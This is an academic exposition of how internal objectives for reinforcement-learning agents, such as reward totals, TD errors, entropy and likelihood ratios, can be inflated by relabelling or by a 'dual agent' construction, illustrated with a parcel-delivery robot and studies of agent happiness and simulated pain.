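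The problem is less serious for battery care, because designers can detect a shifted reading by comparing the gauge with the battery. They have nothing outside the program to compare reward with. Rewards matter to the agent only because they determine which outcomes are worth trading for which others, and many sets of numbers determine the same trades. Tomasik notes that an agent with rewards between −10 and 2 may seem to have more at stake than one with rewards between −1 and 0.2, although a programmer could multiply the second agent's rewards by 1,000 without changing how the algorithm works. Comparing *q* between two agents is therefore even harder to justify than comparing it between two versions of one agent.

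### Interfaces that only relabel

The reward bonus is one case of a more general trick that uses invertible interfaces. An interface is invertible if the agent can recover the original perception exactly and can produce any action in the environment by choosing an action that the interface converts into it. The interface that adds ten points to the robot's charge reading is invertible. So is one that swaps "left" with "right", because the agent can choose "left" to go right. An interface that rounded the charge to the nearest ten would not be invertible, because the agent could not tell 52 from 48.

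Thomas calls an objective inversion-exploitable if some invertible interface without memory changes the objective's value when the agent undoes the interface's effect, and inversion-robust if no such interface can. Total reward is inversion-exploitable, and so is the parcel robot's battery score, since ten extra points can push a healthy reading above 80 per cent.

The restriction to interfaces without memory matters because such an interface converts each perception by a fixed rule. If the rule is also invertible, original and converted perceptions match one to one, so the same bits can represent either, depending on how we read them.

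An interface with memory can give outputs that rereading the same bits cannot. Suppose it passes on both the current charge and the previous one. A current reading of 50 might arrive as (50, 60) if the battery is draining or as (50, 40) if it is charging. No fixed rule can turn the bits for 50 into both pairs, so the machine needs an added place to store the earlier reading. If *q* rises when this interface is installed, the rise reflects a difference in the machine and not just in how it is described, though that difference may be unimportant.

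### Bonuses for the TD error

Defining *q* on the agent's memory instead of its rewards makes the objective inversion-robust, because an agent that undoes an invertible interface ends up with the same memory as before. Thomas shows that this isn't enough to avoid the problems above, using an objective that adds up the agent's TD errors.

Suppose the agent stores each TD error in its memory. The designers rewrite the program so that it stores

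TD error = reward + γ × new estimate − old estimate + c

and subtracts c each time it uses the stored number to update its estimates or its policy. The agent learns exactly as before, while the sum of stored TD errors rises with every step. There is no interface this time, and once again the designers can do the whole thing by reading the stored bits differently.

Designers can also raise the TD error without c, by lowering all of the agent's value estimates. This answers a critic who objects that the stored number is no longer the TD error when c is included, and that *q* should use the original formula. If every estimate falls by d, the formula subtracts d less for the old state and adds only γd less for the new one, so the result rises by (1 − γ)d.

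For example, when the two-state parcel robot makes a delivery that leaves its battery high, its TD error is 0.31 with γ = 0.9. If the designers lower all the estimates by 10, the estimate for a high battery falls from 6.90 to −3.10, and the TD error becomes 1 + 0.9 × (−3.10) + 3.10 = 1.31. The program adds the 10 back whenever it needs an estimate, so the robot's behaviour stays the same. (With γ = 1 this particular shift has no effect.)

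More generally, an objective is representation-exploitable if changing only how we read a physical system's perceptions, memories and actions can change its value of *q*. It is representation-robust if every permitted reading gives the same value. Permitted readings must be invertible, agree on when an episode ends, and follow fixed rules that do not depend on chance. If they could depend on chance, we could read a random sequence of perceptions and actions from an object that never changes, such as a brick, and it would count as a model of any agent.

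A permitted reading may, however, change with the clock. If every episode has the same length, the clock alone determines how many steps have passed since the episode began, so such a reading can include the factor (a/b)ᵏ. The designers can then make the two scores agree perfectly without building the interface that made *p* and *q* equal.

### Fixing the reading

Thomas offers three solutions, which designers can combine: limiting the systems being compared, specifying which reading is correct, and using only representation-robust objectives.

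Limiting the systems means allowing so few interfaces and algorithms that no two of them could describe the same machine. The simplest step is to remove the interface, which rules out the reward bonus but not the TD-error bonus, since that needs no interface. A stricter limit would allow only one learning algorithm, with its TD errors multiplied by different positive constants. Even then, Thomas conjectures but does not prove that in some environments each constant corresponds to a different machine. Such limits also make *q* less useful, since it can no longer be used to compare very different agents.

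Fixing the reading is attractive if some representations are privileged. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that mental states depend on how a system represents things, for example whether it uses analogue quantities, symbols or picture-like representations. If so, two machines that compute the same function might differ in what they feel, and we might one day use a theory of experience to determine which number a given pattern of bits or neural activity stands for. Total reward would then be a good objective, because the shifted encoding would be wrong.

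Existing proposals only sort representations into broad kinds. Requiring rewards to be digital, for example, allows both the ordinary encoding and one in which each pattern stands for a number higher by 1. Thomas conjectures that restricting rewards to any one of these kinds would not be enough to fix a zero point. A theory would have to explain why a particular pattern means 0 rather than 1, and it is hard to see what in a reinforcement learner could determine that.

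Philosophers have discussed a related problem for decades. Hilary Putnam argued that if a system performs a computation whenever its states can be matched with the computation's steps, then an ordinary rock performs every computation of a certain simple kind. In a similar thought experiment credited to Ian Hinckfuss, a pail of water in the sun contains so much microscopic activity that some part of it might briefly match a human mind. A common reply is that the match must also hold for what the system would have done in other circumstances. This requirement makes it harder to claim that the rock computes, but David Chalmers showed that an object with a reliable clock and an adjustable dial can still meet it for computations that take no input.

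The reply doesn't help with the reward bonus, because the shifted encoding matches the robot's computation in every possible situation. Each pattern still has exactly one meaning, and each operation still has the right effect. Both descriptions are equally accurate and have the robot running a learning algorithm, so the dispute is only over which one gives the correct score.

A more radical option is to define *q* on the physical system itself, so that nothing has to be read from it. But a formula needs numbers or other mathematical objects as inputs, and Thomas points out that we get these only by choosing a way to represent the system.

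### Scores that survive relabelling

An objective can avoid the problem if it uses only how often different values occur and ignores what the values are called. The standard example is Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable a variable is. If a variable takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose the parcel robot recharges whenever its battery is low. In the long run its battery is high on two-thirds of steps and low on one-third, so the entropy of its battery reading is 0.918 bits. The entropy would be the same if we wrote "high" as 37 and "low" as 164. Thomas gives the discounted sum of the entropies of the agent's perceptions as an example of a representation-robust objective.

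This works only for variables with separate possible values. For a continuous variable, the corresponding formula does depend on the reading. For example, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 0 bits by that formula, and doubling the number raises its entropy to 1 bit.

A different formula for *q* will not help if *q* depends only on the distribution of a single continuous real-valued variable, such as the reward at one step. Suppose we replace each value by the share of the distribution that lies below it, so that the median becomes 0.5 and a value that exceeds 90 per cent of the distribution becomes 0.9. The new variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was. If the original distribution has no gaps, we can reverse the replacement, so it is a permitted rereading. A robust objective must therefore give each such variable the same score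 before and after the replacement. Since all these variables have the same distribution afterwards, they must all get the same score. The only robust objectives are therefore constants, which can't be used to compare anything.

This rules out the mean, the median and the variance of the agent's reward. Doubling every reward multiplies the variance by four, although adding the same bonus to every reward leaves it unchanged. In the slides, Thomas extends the point to any single number computed from the agent's whole history, such as its total discounted reward, unless that number was already independent of the reading.

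Mutual information measures how much one variable tells us about another. Reversibly relabelling a perception doesn't change its mutual information with an action, whether the variables are discrete or continuous. The proof uses the fact that processing a signal can't add information about something else. Relabelling therefore can't raise the mutual information. Undoing the relabelling can't raise it either, so the relabelling can't have lowered it.

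One objective of this kind, from Thomas's slides, adds up the mutual information between each perception and the action that follows it. If the robot recharges whenever its battery is low, the battery reading fully determines the action, and the mutual information is 0.918 bits per step in the long run. It is zero for a robot that always delivers or one that tosses a coin. Designers can raise this score only by making the robot's actions depend more on what it perceives, which may or may not suit the task. Recharging on a low battery is also the best policy for deliveries when the discount factor is 0.9, but always delivering is best when it is 0, so the two objectives then conflict and relabelling can't remove the conflict.

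The KL divergence that Wu and colleagues use as a penalty also stays the same if designers relabel the outcomes and the preferred distribution in the same way. An objective based on how much each update changes the probability of the agent's latest action is robust too, at least when the states, actions and policy parameters are discrete.

### Robust scores can be empty too

Redescribing a system can't raise a robust objective, but designers can still raise it without improving anything. Suppose an interface attaches a random bit to each of the robot's perceptions, and the robot ignores it. The entropy of every perception rises by one bit, which with γ = 0.9 adds up to 10 bits to *q* in each episode, while the robot delivers the same parcels by the same routes. If *q* uses the mutual information between perceptions and actions, the robot can copy the random bit into its action, and the interface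 can delete it before the action reaches the wheels. This also adds one bit per step. Both methods need real hardware to supply the random bits, but it still seems unlikely that an agent would be better off for being shown noise.

Entropy also depends on what might have happened to the agent but didn't. Suppose a machine tosses a coin when it starts up, then shows its agent either a red screen or a blue one for the rest of the run. At every step, the entropy of the agent's perception is one bit. If the machine always shows red, the entropy is zero. An agent that sees a red screen for the whole run has the same perceptions in both cases, but its *q* is much higher with the coin toss because the screen could have been blue.

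Entropy's most serious flaw is that it ignores whether rewards are good or bad. A robot that earns 1 on 90 per cent of steps and −3 on the rest has a reward entropy of 0.469 bits, and so does a robot that earns −3 on 90 per cent of steps and 1 on the rest. This follows from the property that made entropy attractive, which is that it depends only on how often each reward occurs and not on the reward's value.

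A more complicated objective might recover the difference from how the agent responds. A working learner gradually does less of whatever leads to −3 and more of what leads to 1, however the bits are interpreted. This is close to Tomasik's view of happiness as the whole collection of an organism's responses to things that benefit it. On that view, the sign of a number has no special importance. Tomasik isn't much troubled that adding a constant can turn an agent's punishments into rewards, and doubts that the words "happy" and "suffering" always apply to such simple systems. The essay compares such a system to a tree stump, which is more like a chair when someone sits on it, more like a table under a tablecloth, and may not be much like either otherwise.

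## Can one agent do the task while another satisfies the internal objective?

So far, the same program has delivered the parcels and determined *q*. Designers can instead split these roles between two programs, one that delivers the parcels and another that only determines *q*. These programs don't compete because, unlike modules in a single agent, they don't share a body. Thomas calls this the dual agent-environment strategy and shows that it makes the problem trivial, though few people would accept it as a solution.

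### Building the second agent

The construction uses Thomas's three-part system of base environment, interface and agent:

1. Find the algorithm that does the task best, ignoring the internal objective. Call it the worker.
2. Find the agent and environment that together give the highest *q*, ignoring the task. Call this agent the resident and its environment the home. Designers can invent the home for this purpose.
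3. Put the worker and the home inside the interface.
4. Connect the resident to the interface and call it "the agent".

Thomas calls the worker the dual agent and the home the dual environment. If nobody knows the best worker or home, designers use the best they can find.

For the parcel robot, the worker can be the program that runs the battery down and charges it to full every evening, which delivers 100 parcels a day. The home can be a simulated building that contains only a gauge, which always shows 60 per cent. The resident can be any program that reads the gauge. One time step in the afternoon, when the real battery is at 12 per cent, runs as follows:

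1. The real building moves to a new state, and the interface receives a perception of it, including the charge of 12 per cent.
2. Inside the interface, the worker updates its memory and decides to deliver another parcel. The home also moves to its next state, and the interface passes the home's reading of 60 per cent to the resident.
3. The resident updates its memory and picks an action, such as waiting.
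4. The interface applies the resident's action to the home and sends the worker's action to the real wheels.

The resident never receives any information about the real building, and its actions never affect it.

### Why both scores reach their maximum

*p* depends only on what happens in the real building, so it is 100, the same as if the worker controlled the robot directly. No other design can do better, because any combination of interface and agent affects the building just as some single algorithm would, and the worker is the best such algorithm.

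*q* depends only on the resident, so it is also 100, the same as it would be without the parcel robot. This is the maximum too, because the designers chose the best possible pair of agent and environment.

Designers can replace the worker without affecting *q*, and the resident without affecting *p*. If the possible workers deliver between 0 and 100 parcels and the possible residents have between 0 and 100 per cent healthy readings, every combination of the two scores is achievable, so the achievable set is a rectangle whose top right corner dominates every other point. The Pareto front is that corner alone, and the shadow price is zero for every floor that at least one resident can meet. With the original robot, a floor of 90 halved the number of deliveries.

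It no longer matters how designers combine the scores, because the same system can satisfy a weighted sum, a floor on either score and a tie-breaker. If *q* has no upper limit, as with total reward, the rectangle has no top edge, and designers can always find a better resident.

A representation-robust objective doesn't prevent this, because the resident and its home are real additions to the machine rather than a new way of reading its memory. Suppose *q* is the mutual information between each perception and the action that follows it. The home can show the resident one of 256 equally likely symbols at every step, and the resident can repeat it as its action. This gives 8 bits per step, far more than the parcel robot's own readings and actions can provide.

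The end of the episode can still link the two halves. Thomas assumes that when an episode ends in the base environment, the interface also ends it for the agent. Suppose the worker gets −1 for every step until it reaches a customer's door, while the resident gets 1 for each of those steps. The trade-off then returns, because a slower delivery gives the worker less reward and the resident more.

For rewards, designers can fix this with the final payment from the reward bonus. With γ = 0.9, a payment of 10 makes the resident's return exactly 10 however long the delivery takes. An objective that counts healthy readings has no such payment, so the link would remain. It would disappear if *q* were the share of readings that are healthy.

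### What the construction needs

The worker needs an interface to run in, so the original trade-off returns in full if designers remove the interface or allow only one that alters nothing.

Forbidding the interface to have any memory is a weaker restriction and may not be enough. Without memory, the interface has only the agent's action when it sends an action to the wheels, so it can't use the building's state at that point. But it can make the decision earlier and pass it through the agent. For the two-state parcel robot, it could show the agent a charge of 60 per cent along with the word "deliver" when the real battery is high, or "recharge" when it is low. The agent copies the word, and the interface passes the action on to the wheels. Both scores are again at their maximum, provided that a fixed rule is good enough for the task and *q* doesn't depend on which action the agent takes.

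The construction also relies on Thomas's *p* leaving out the energy used for computation. Suppose designers count that energy, and the resident runs on the robot's battery. If the resident uses as much electricity as one delivery, the robot delivers 99 parcels a day with a *q* of 100, so the trade-off returns but is tiny. If the resident is a large neural network that uses as much as 50 deliveries, the robot delivers only 50 parcels, which is no better than working half days. For a simple objective like battery readings, the resident can be so small that its energy use hardly matters.

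Finally, this works only if designers do not care about the worker's own internal state. If they require the worker's gauge to be healthy on 60 per cent of steps, the best policy in the table is again the midday recharge, with 92 parcels a day. The resident does not change this, so the original trade-off remains in full.

### Where the agent ends

Thomas assumes the agent boundary is already settled, with the interface outside it. The same would happen if designers built nothing and only moved the boundary. Suppose a toy robot in another building sits on its charger all day with its battery at 60 per cent. Designers could call the toy's program "the agent" and count the parcel robot's program and the toy's surroundings as the interface. The recorded *q* would rise to 100, although neither robot had changed.

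Smaller shifts of the boundary can also change *q*. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) considers a step that processes observations before a learner uses them. We can count this step as part of the agent or the environment. The choice generally changes the optimal values in the theory, but for many algorithms it doesn't change behaviour.

For example, suppose the parcel robot's charge readings alternate between 85 and 65, and a small program averages each reading with the previous one. The robot drives the same routes whether this program is part of the agent or part of the environment. If it is part of the agent, the agent perceives the original readings, and half of them are healthy. If it is part of the environment, the agent always perceives 75, which is healthy.

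The usual definitions don't determine which part of a system is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that turns a history of interaction into the probabilities of its next action, and an environment as a rule that turns a history into the probabilities of the next observation. Swapping the names "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, so we could just as well call the home the agent and the resident its environment.

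*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on four choices: where we draw its boundary, which causal variables we use to decide whether it causes its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes three levels of information processing and holds that only systems capable of the highest level can be agents.

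Such a test might disqualify a resident that only reads a constant gauge, but designers could respond by building a more sophisticated resident. The test also gives only a necessary condition for agency, so passing it wouldn't prove that the worker is an agent, and agency is not the same as having experiences.

### Thomas's objection and possible repairs

Thomas objects that the strategy ignores the experience of the agent that does the task. Suppose the experimenter with the two-compartment box leaves the first rat there with its electric shocks and gives a second rat good food and company in another room. If the experimenter counts the first rat as part of the equipment, *q* is as high as it can be for a rat, and the first rat still crosses when the light comes on, but it is no better off than before.

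In the slides, Thomas says the dual strategy "is always the answer" once the formulation includes an interface. Thomas therefore drops the interface and returns to an ordinary agent and environment. This is the clearest fix, but it also excludes the changes the interface was meant to describe, such as replacing shocks with food. Thomas leaves open whether another rule could exclude the dual strategy while keeping the useful interfaces.

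Designers could allow only workers that have no experiences. Thomas notes that this would require a theory of which parts of a system have experiences, and researchers don't agree on one. Schubert, in *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness*, concludes that engineers will be able to build machines that interact as capably as humans but lack subjective consciousness. Berg, in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, argues that the process by which a learner evaluates its progress towards a goal is itself conscious experience. If Berg is right, a worker that learns on the job must have experiences. A fixed delivery schedule might have none, but if designers found it by training a learner, that learner would have had experiences during training.

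If designers had a worker without experiences, they could let it deliver the parcels and wouldn't need the resident to protect anyone. The resident would matter only if the designers also wanted to create an agent with good experiences.

Another repair is to score the whole system, which Thomas suggests as future work. One reason to consider this, from Tomasik's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), is that in a simple program written as one list of instructions, it may not be clear which lines are the agent and which are the environment, and the program as a whole may also matter morally.

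Designers would still have to decide how the parts contribute to the total. Suppose the worker uses the dawn top-up, which has a *q* of 30, and each resident has a *q* of 100. The table shows three ways to combine these values.

| Score for the whole system | Worker alone | With 1 resident | With 9 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 130 | 930 |
| Average | 30 | 65 | 93 |
| Lowest | 30 | 30 | 30 |

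With the sum or the average, designers can still raise the score by adding residents and doing nothing for the worker. An entropy-based score would behave like the sum, because the entropies of independent parts add up. Using the lowest score stops designers from raising the score this way and restores the worker's original trade-off. But it requires a list of the parts that count, and someone who left the worker off the list could use the dual strategy again.

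### When a second agent really helps

Some objectives can legitimately be left to a second agent. Suppose a charging robot swaps the parcel robot's battery for one at 75 per cent whenever the charge falls to 25. The parcel robot's readings then stay healthy, and if the day's swaps take as long as two deliveries, it still delivers 98 parcels a day. This is a real improvement because *q* still describes the batteries that power the deliveries. Designers should also count the readings of the spare batteries and the charging robot's own battery, because the wear may only have moved to them.

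Switching off the second agent helps distinguish this from the dual strategy. The parcel robot's battery would wear out faster without the charging robot, whereas removing the resident would change nothing for the parcel robot or the building.

For energy use, the answer depends on which machine's consumption the designers want to reduce. Moving the robot's computation to a server lets the robot drive further on each charge. That is enough if the designers want a longer range, but if they want a smaller electricity bill, they also have to count the server's consumption.

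If designers want curiosity for the information it produces, a separate agent can do the exploring. A second robot could explore the building and share its map with the parcel robot. Some training methods similarly use separate exploratory policies to improve the policy they deploy. An agent that explored an invented building might earn as much curiosity reward, but its map would be useless for deliveries.

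A rule of conduct applies to the agent whose actions affect people. A resident that never hits anyone in an empty simulated corridor does not protect the people the parcel robot might bump into. A second agent could help by watching the real corridor and stopping the parcel robot's wheels when somebody steps in front of it. Designers would still count the parcel robot's collisions, and if the extra stops delayed deliveries, they would still face a trade-off.

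Likewise, if the worker has bad experiences, a second agent can help only by changing the worker's situation, for example by taking over the part of the job that causes them. The second agent may then have the bad experiences instead. Someone who wants as much good experience in the world as possible might still count a happy resident as a gain. But they could create one without a parcel robot, and the worker's experiences would be just as bad.

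## What happens when the internal objective depends on the learning signal itself?

No other machine can take over the parcel robot's TD errors the way a charging robot can take over its battery care, because the parcel robot computes these errors from its own rewards and value estimates and uses them to learn. If *q* scores the errors, or the changes they cause, then anything that makes the robot a better or worse learner also changes *q*.

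### What the TD errors add up to

Suppose *q* is the discounted sum of the TD errors in one run, with the same discount factor that the agent learns with, and the value estimates V stay fixed during the run. Write s₀, s₁, s₂ for the states and R₁, R₂, R₃ for the rewards. Then *q* is

(R₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)) + γ(R₂ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)) + γ²(R₃ + γV(s₃) − V(s₂)) + …

Every estimate after the first appears twice with the same weight, once added and once subtracted, so these terms cancel as the potentials do in reward shaping. The estimate for the end of the run is zero, which leaves

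*q* = G − V(s₀)

The discounted sum of the TD errors over an episode is the return minus the initial value estimate. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a three-step episode has value estimates of 2, 1.5 and 1 at the start of each step and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the TD errors are 0.35, −0.6 and 0. Their discounted sum is −0.19, which equals the return of 1.81 minus the initial estimate of 2.

If task performance is this return, there is no trade-off while the estimates stay fixed, because every policy's *q* is its return minus the same number. But *q* also rises if V(s₀) falls, even when the robot works no better. If V(s₀) is the true expected return, *q* is zero on average, however good the policy is.

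Learning moves the estimates towards the true values, so it gradually removes any surplus. Suppose the robot makes one delivery per run, always earns 10, and moves its estimate by a fraction α of each TD error. With an initial estimate of 0 and α = 0.1, the errors are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on. Since each update adds α times the error to the estimate, all the errors together add up to

(final estimate − initial estimate) / α = (10 − 0) / 0.1 = 100

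With α = 0.01 the total is 1,000, so a robot that takes ten times as long to learn a delivery's value gets ten times the *q*. If the estimate starts at 20, the total for α = 0.1 is −100. The deliveries are the same in all three cases. The conflict is between *q* and accurate prediction, and it affects the task only if the robot uses its estimates to choose its actions.

If *q* has its own discount factor, the terms no longer cancel exactly, but the expected total is still zero when the estimates are accurate.

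### Happiness as doing better than expected

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose defining an agent's happiness at each step as its TD error. They set aside whether the agent consciously experiences anything. They treat reward as the counterpart of pleasure and distinguish it from happiness, partly because designers can inflate reward by adding a constant.

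The TD error copes better with such changes. If designers multiply every reward by c and add d, then once the estimates have adjusted, each TD error is c times what it was and d has dropped out. The sign stays the same, so we can still say whether the agent is happy. We can't say whether one agent is happier than another, because c could be anything. (The TD-error bonuses described earlier still work, since they change how we read the estimates and not only the rewards.)

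Daswani and Leike split happiness into payout, the reward minus the expected reward, and good news, any change in the future reward the agent expects. In their example, a passenger on a budget flight gets a free drink just before hearing that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that the passenger is unhappy overall. Each part can come from luck or pessimism. Luck averages out, and pessimism disappears as the agent learns, so an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero.

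An agent can have negative expected happiness even when its value estimates are optimal. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate the value of behaving optimally while the agent still takes exploratory actions. In the two-state parcel robot, delivering on a low battery is worth 0.30 less than recharging, so a robot with optimal value estimates has an average TD error of −0.30 when it explores by making that delivery. An algorithm that estimates the value of what the agent actually does, including exploration, has an average TD error of zero once it has learned. Daswani and Leike conclude that agents using such algorithms are happier on average than Q-learners, though a robot of each kind could deliver exactly the same parcels.

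Low expectations don't always raise *q*, because they can stop an agent from trying things. In another of Daswani and Leike's examples, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to move to a place that gives it 2 at every step. If its estimate for moving is slightly below zero, it never moves, and its rewards and TD errors are all zero. If the estimate is slightly above zero, it moves, and its first TD error is about −1 and the next is about 2. With γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the better place then climbs from about 0 to 4, so the TD errors there add up to about 40. The more optimistic agent therefore gets both more reward and a higher *q*.

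Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and regularly rated their happiness. Their model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model based only on accumulated reward, so the data don't favour TD errors over reward. They call the result inconclusive and point out that the expected reward in the experiment was close to zero, which makes the two models hard to tell apart. The definition fits the finding that people often return to their usual level of happiness after a large gain or loss, but it doesn't explain why that level differs between people.

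### Habituation, comparison and simulated pain

A signal that fades with success might still be useful for learning. Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, build on a happiness function that Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan proposed in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2022):

happiness = w₁ × task reward + w₂ × expectation term + w₃ × comparison term

The expectation term measures an outcome against what the agent expected, so it shrinks as the agent gets used to a reward. The comparison term measures the outcome against an aspiration level. Petrowski and Gašić subtract a fourth term, w₄ × pain, and call the result well-being. The agent learns from well-being, but they judge its performance by task reward alone, as in the optimal reward problem.

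Pain is the agent's estimate of the probability that it is in a hidden "pain" state. After each step it counts negative happiness as a noxious observation and anything else as harmless, then updates the probability. Petrowski and Gašić took two sets of parameters from earlier models of human pain:

- In the normal model, a noxious observation has probability 0.8 in pain and 0.1 otherwise, and pain usually ends quickly.
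- In the "chronic" model, a noxious observation has probability 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, and pain usually persists.

The agents lived on a seven-by-seven grid where one cell held food, worth 1 for every step they spent there. In one version, the agents lived for 2,500 steps and the food never moved. In the other, they lived for 5,000 steps and the food moved to a different corner every 1,250. The table shows how many steps each kind of agent spent on the food, averaged over 300 runs with its best settings.

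| Food | Happiness based on | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Task reward | 1,859 | 2,280 | 2,266 |
| Fixed | Expectation | 1,973 | 2,296 | 2,295 |
| Fixed | Comparison | 2,272 | 2,269 | 2,270 |
| Moving | Task reward | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Moving | Expectation | 2,371 | 3,896 | 4,198 |

With fixed food, comparison alone raised the score from 1,859 to 2,272, and adding pain did not raise it further. With moving food, chronic pain gave the best results in both rows. When happiness combined task reward and expectation, an agent with chronic pain also outperformed one with normal pain, by 4,215 steps to 3,814. The cumulative well-being of that agent with chronic pain was negative throughout its life, and its momentary well-being rose to about zero only when it reached the food. But the result depended on the settings, and other agents with chronic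 pain in the same group performed worst.

This looks like a stark trade-off between task performance and well-being, but the parameters suggest a simpler explanation. In the chronic model, observations carry no information, because a noxious one is equally likely in both states. The pain estimate therefore stays at about 0.78 whatever happens. The best chronic agent in the fourth row had weights of 0.7 on task reward and 0.9 on pain, so its well-being was

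- 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.78 = 0 on the food
- 0 − 0.9 × 0.78 = −0.7 everywhere else

The normal agent in that row also had a nearly constant pain estimate. Task reward is never negative, so the agent never made a noxious observation, and its estimate soon settled at about 0.05.

In this row, "pain" means subtracting a constant from every reward. That leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can help the agent to explore. If the value estimates start at zero, every action that fails to reach food soon looks worse than the ones the agent hasn't tried. An aspiration level has the same effect, which probably explains why adding pain to comparison didn't help. The best agent without pain made random moves on 10 per cent of steps, while the two with pain did so on only 1 per cent.

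Designers could get the same behaviour without negative rewards by giving the agent 0.7 on the food and 0 elsewhere, and starting every value estimate 70 higher. The increase is 70 because the discount factor is 0.99, and 0.7/(1 − 0.99) = 70. The agent would have the same TD errors and make the same moves, but its cumulative well-being would be about +2,900 instead of −600. The agent therefore didn't need a negative total to find food.

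Both versions look worse when judged by their TD errors. If the chronic agent's estimates start at zero and its rewards are never positive, its estimates can only fall, so its TD errors must add up to a negative number. In the other version, the estimates start higher and fall by the same amount. The high estimates make the agent search, but most of what it finds is worse than it estimated.

All these quantities are variables in small programs, and none of the results is evidence that the agents feel anything. Petrowski and Gašić say that their models don't represent clinical pain.

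### Does a prediction error feel like anything?

The case for linking TD errors with good experiences is based largely on dopamine. In monkeys, some dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, so their firing resembles a TD error. Popular accounts also call dopamine the "feel-good" hormone. Thomas combines these two ideas into the hypothesis that an agent's experience is better when its accumulated prediction errors are larger, and then gives reasons to doubt it.

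The main objection is that dopamine seems to track wanting more than liking. Thomas cites a review by the neuroscientists Berridge and Kringelbach of experiments on a small brain region involved in pleasure. Injecting certain opioids there doubled the signs that animals liked a sweet taste. Stimulating dopamine there increased their desire to eat as much as the opioids did, but didn't change how much they seemed to like the taste. People with addictions can also want a drug intensely without enjoying it. If TD errors play the role of dopamine, an agent with a high total might be strongly motivated without enjoying itself. The match between dopamine and TD errors is also disputed, since some studies find it only for positive errors.

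Berg takes the opposite view, that the positive or negative quality of an experience simply is prediction error relative to a goal. Given the result for perfectly informed agents, this would mean that once an agent had finished learning, its experiences would be neither good nor bad on average, however well its life was going.

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what role a state must play to count as feeling good or bad. On this account, the state must pick out something, such as a current action or an imagined situation, and motivate the agent to pursue or avoid it. The state must also be conscious, and it probably has to feed into further thinking instead of causing an action directly. A reward in training often doesn't play this role. In a simple case, a network processes an input and produces an action, and the training program then uses the reward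 to adjust the network. Butlin argues that the reward can't produce a feeling about the input during that processing, because it doesn't affect how the network processed the input.

Other systems might pass, such as some models that take past rewards as inputs and can connect them with earlier actions. AlphaGo might also pass, because it evaluates imagined board positions to choose a move. It does this during play, when it is neither receiving rewards nor learning. So if Butlin is right, a sum of TD errors could include states that aren't felt and miss some that might be.

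### Scoring what the agent learns to repeat

Thomas tries a different objective that looks at what a TD error does. A positive error usually reinforces the last action, making it more likely in the same situation, and a negative error inhibits it. The likelihood ratio measures the change:

L = probability of the action after the update / probability before it

If the robot recharges with probability 0.50 when its battery is low and an update raises this to 0.55, L is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1. If the update lowers it to 0.45, L is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. One version of *q* adds up these ratios over the agent's life, and another averages them within each episode.

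The ratio is robust to changes in representation because it compares the probability that the same machine takes the same action in the same situation before and after a physical change to its memory. Relabelling the actions doesn't affect either probability, and neither does adding a TD-error bonus that the agent subtracts before learning. To raise this *q*, designers have to change how the agent learns.

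An agent can learn well by reinforcing actions without ever inhibiting them, but this can depend on how often it already takes the good action. Suppose it chooses between a good action and a bad one, and taking the good action raises that action's probability by 0.04, while taking the bad one raises the bad action's probability by 0.01. If the agent takes each action half the time, the good action's probability rises by 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.015 per step on average. If it takes the good action only 10 per cent of the time, the average change is 0.1 × 0.04 − 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.005, and it slowly learns the wrong habit.

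Designers can avoid this problem, at least in theory, by adding the same constant to the TD error in every policy update. Thomas calls this a reinforcement baseline. With a constant of 5, a TD error of −3 becomes 2, so the agent reinforces an action that turned out worse than expected. For an exact policy-gradient method, which moves the policy in the direction that most improves the expected return, the constant does not change the average update. It reinforces each action in proportion to how often the agent takes it, and these effects cancel because the probabilities must add up to 1. Individual updates still change, so the agent may reach the same policy by a different path.

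### When a reinforcement bias is harmless

Thomas tested constants of 0, 1 and 5 in two small worlds, with 500 episodes per run and 100 million runs for each setting. In the first world, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid and loses 1 for each move, so the best possible return is −8. The average return was −14.53 without a constant, −14.48 with a constant of 1 and −14.19 with a constant of 5. The largest constant removed almost all inhibition, and performance improved slightly.

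The second world was a chain of three states. In each of the first two, the agent can stop and earn 1, or continue for no immediate reward. If it reaches the third state, it earns 10. An agent that starts out choosing at random stops early in 75 per cent of its first attempts, and because its value estimates start at zero, each early stop looks like a success. Performance was noticeably worse and varied more between runs with a constant of 1, and was worse still with a constant of 5. The constant strengthens whatever the agent does first, so the agent can become almost certain to stop early before it has learned that reaching the third state earns 10.

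The loss in the chain comes from learning. Going to the end remains the best policy with any constant, and an agent that already followed it would lose nothing. Thomas chose the two worlds to show that both outcomes can happen, so we can't infer from the experiments how common each one is.

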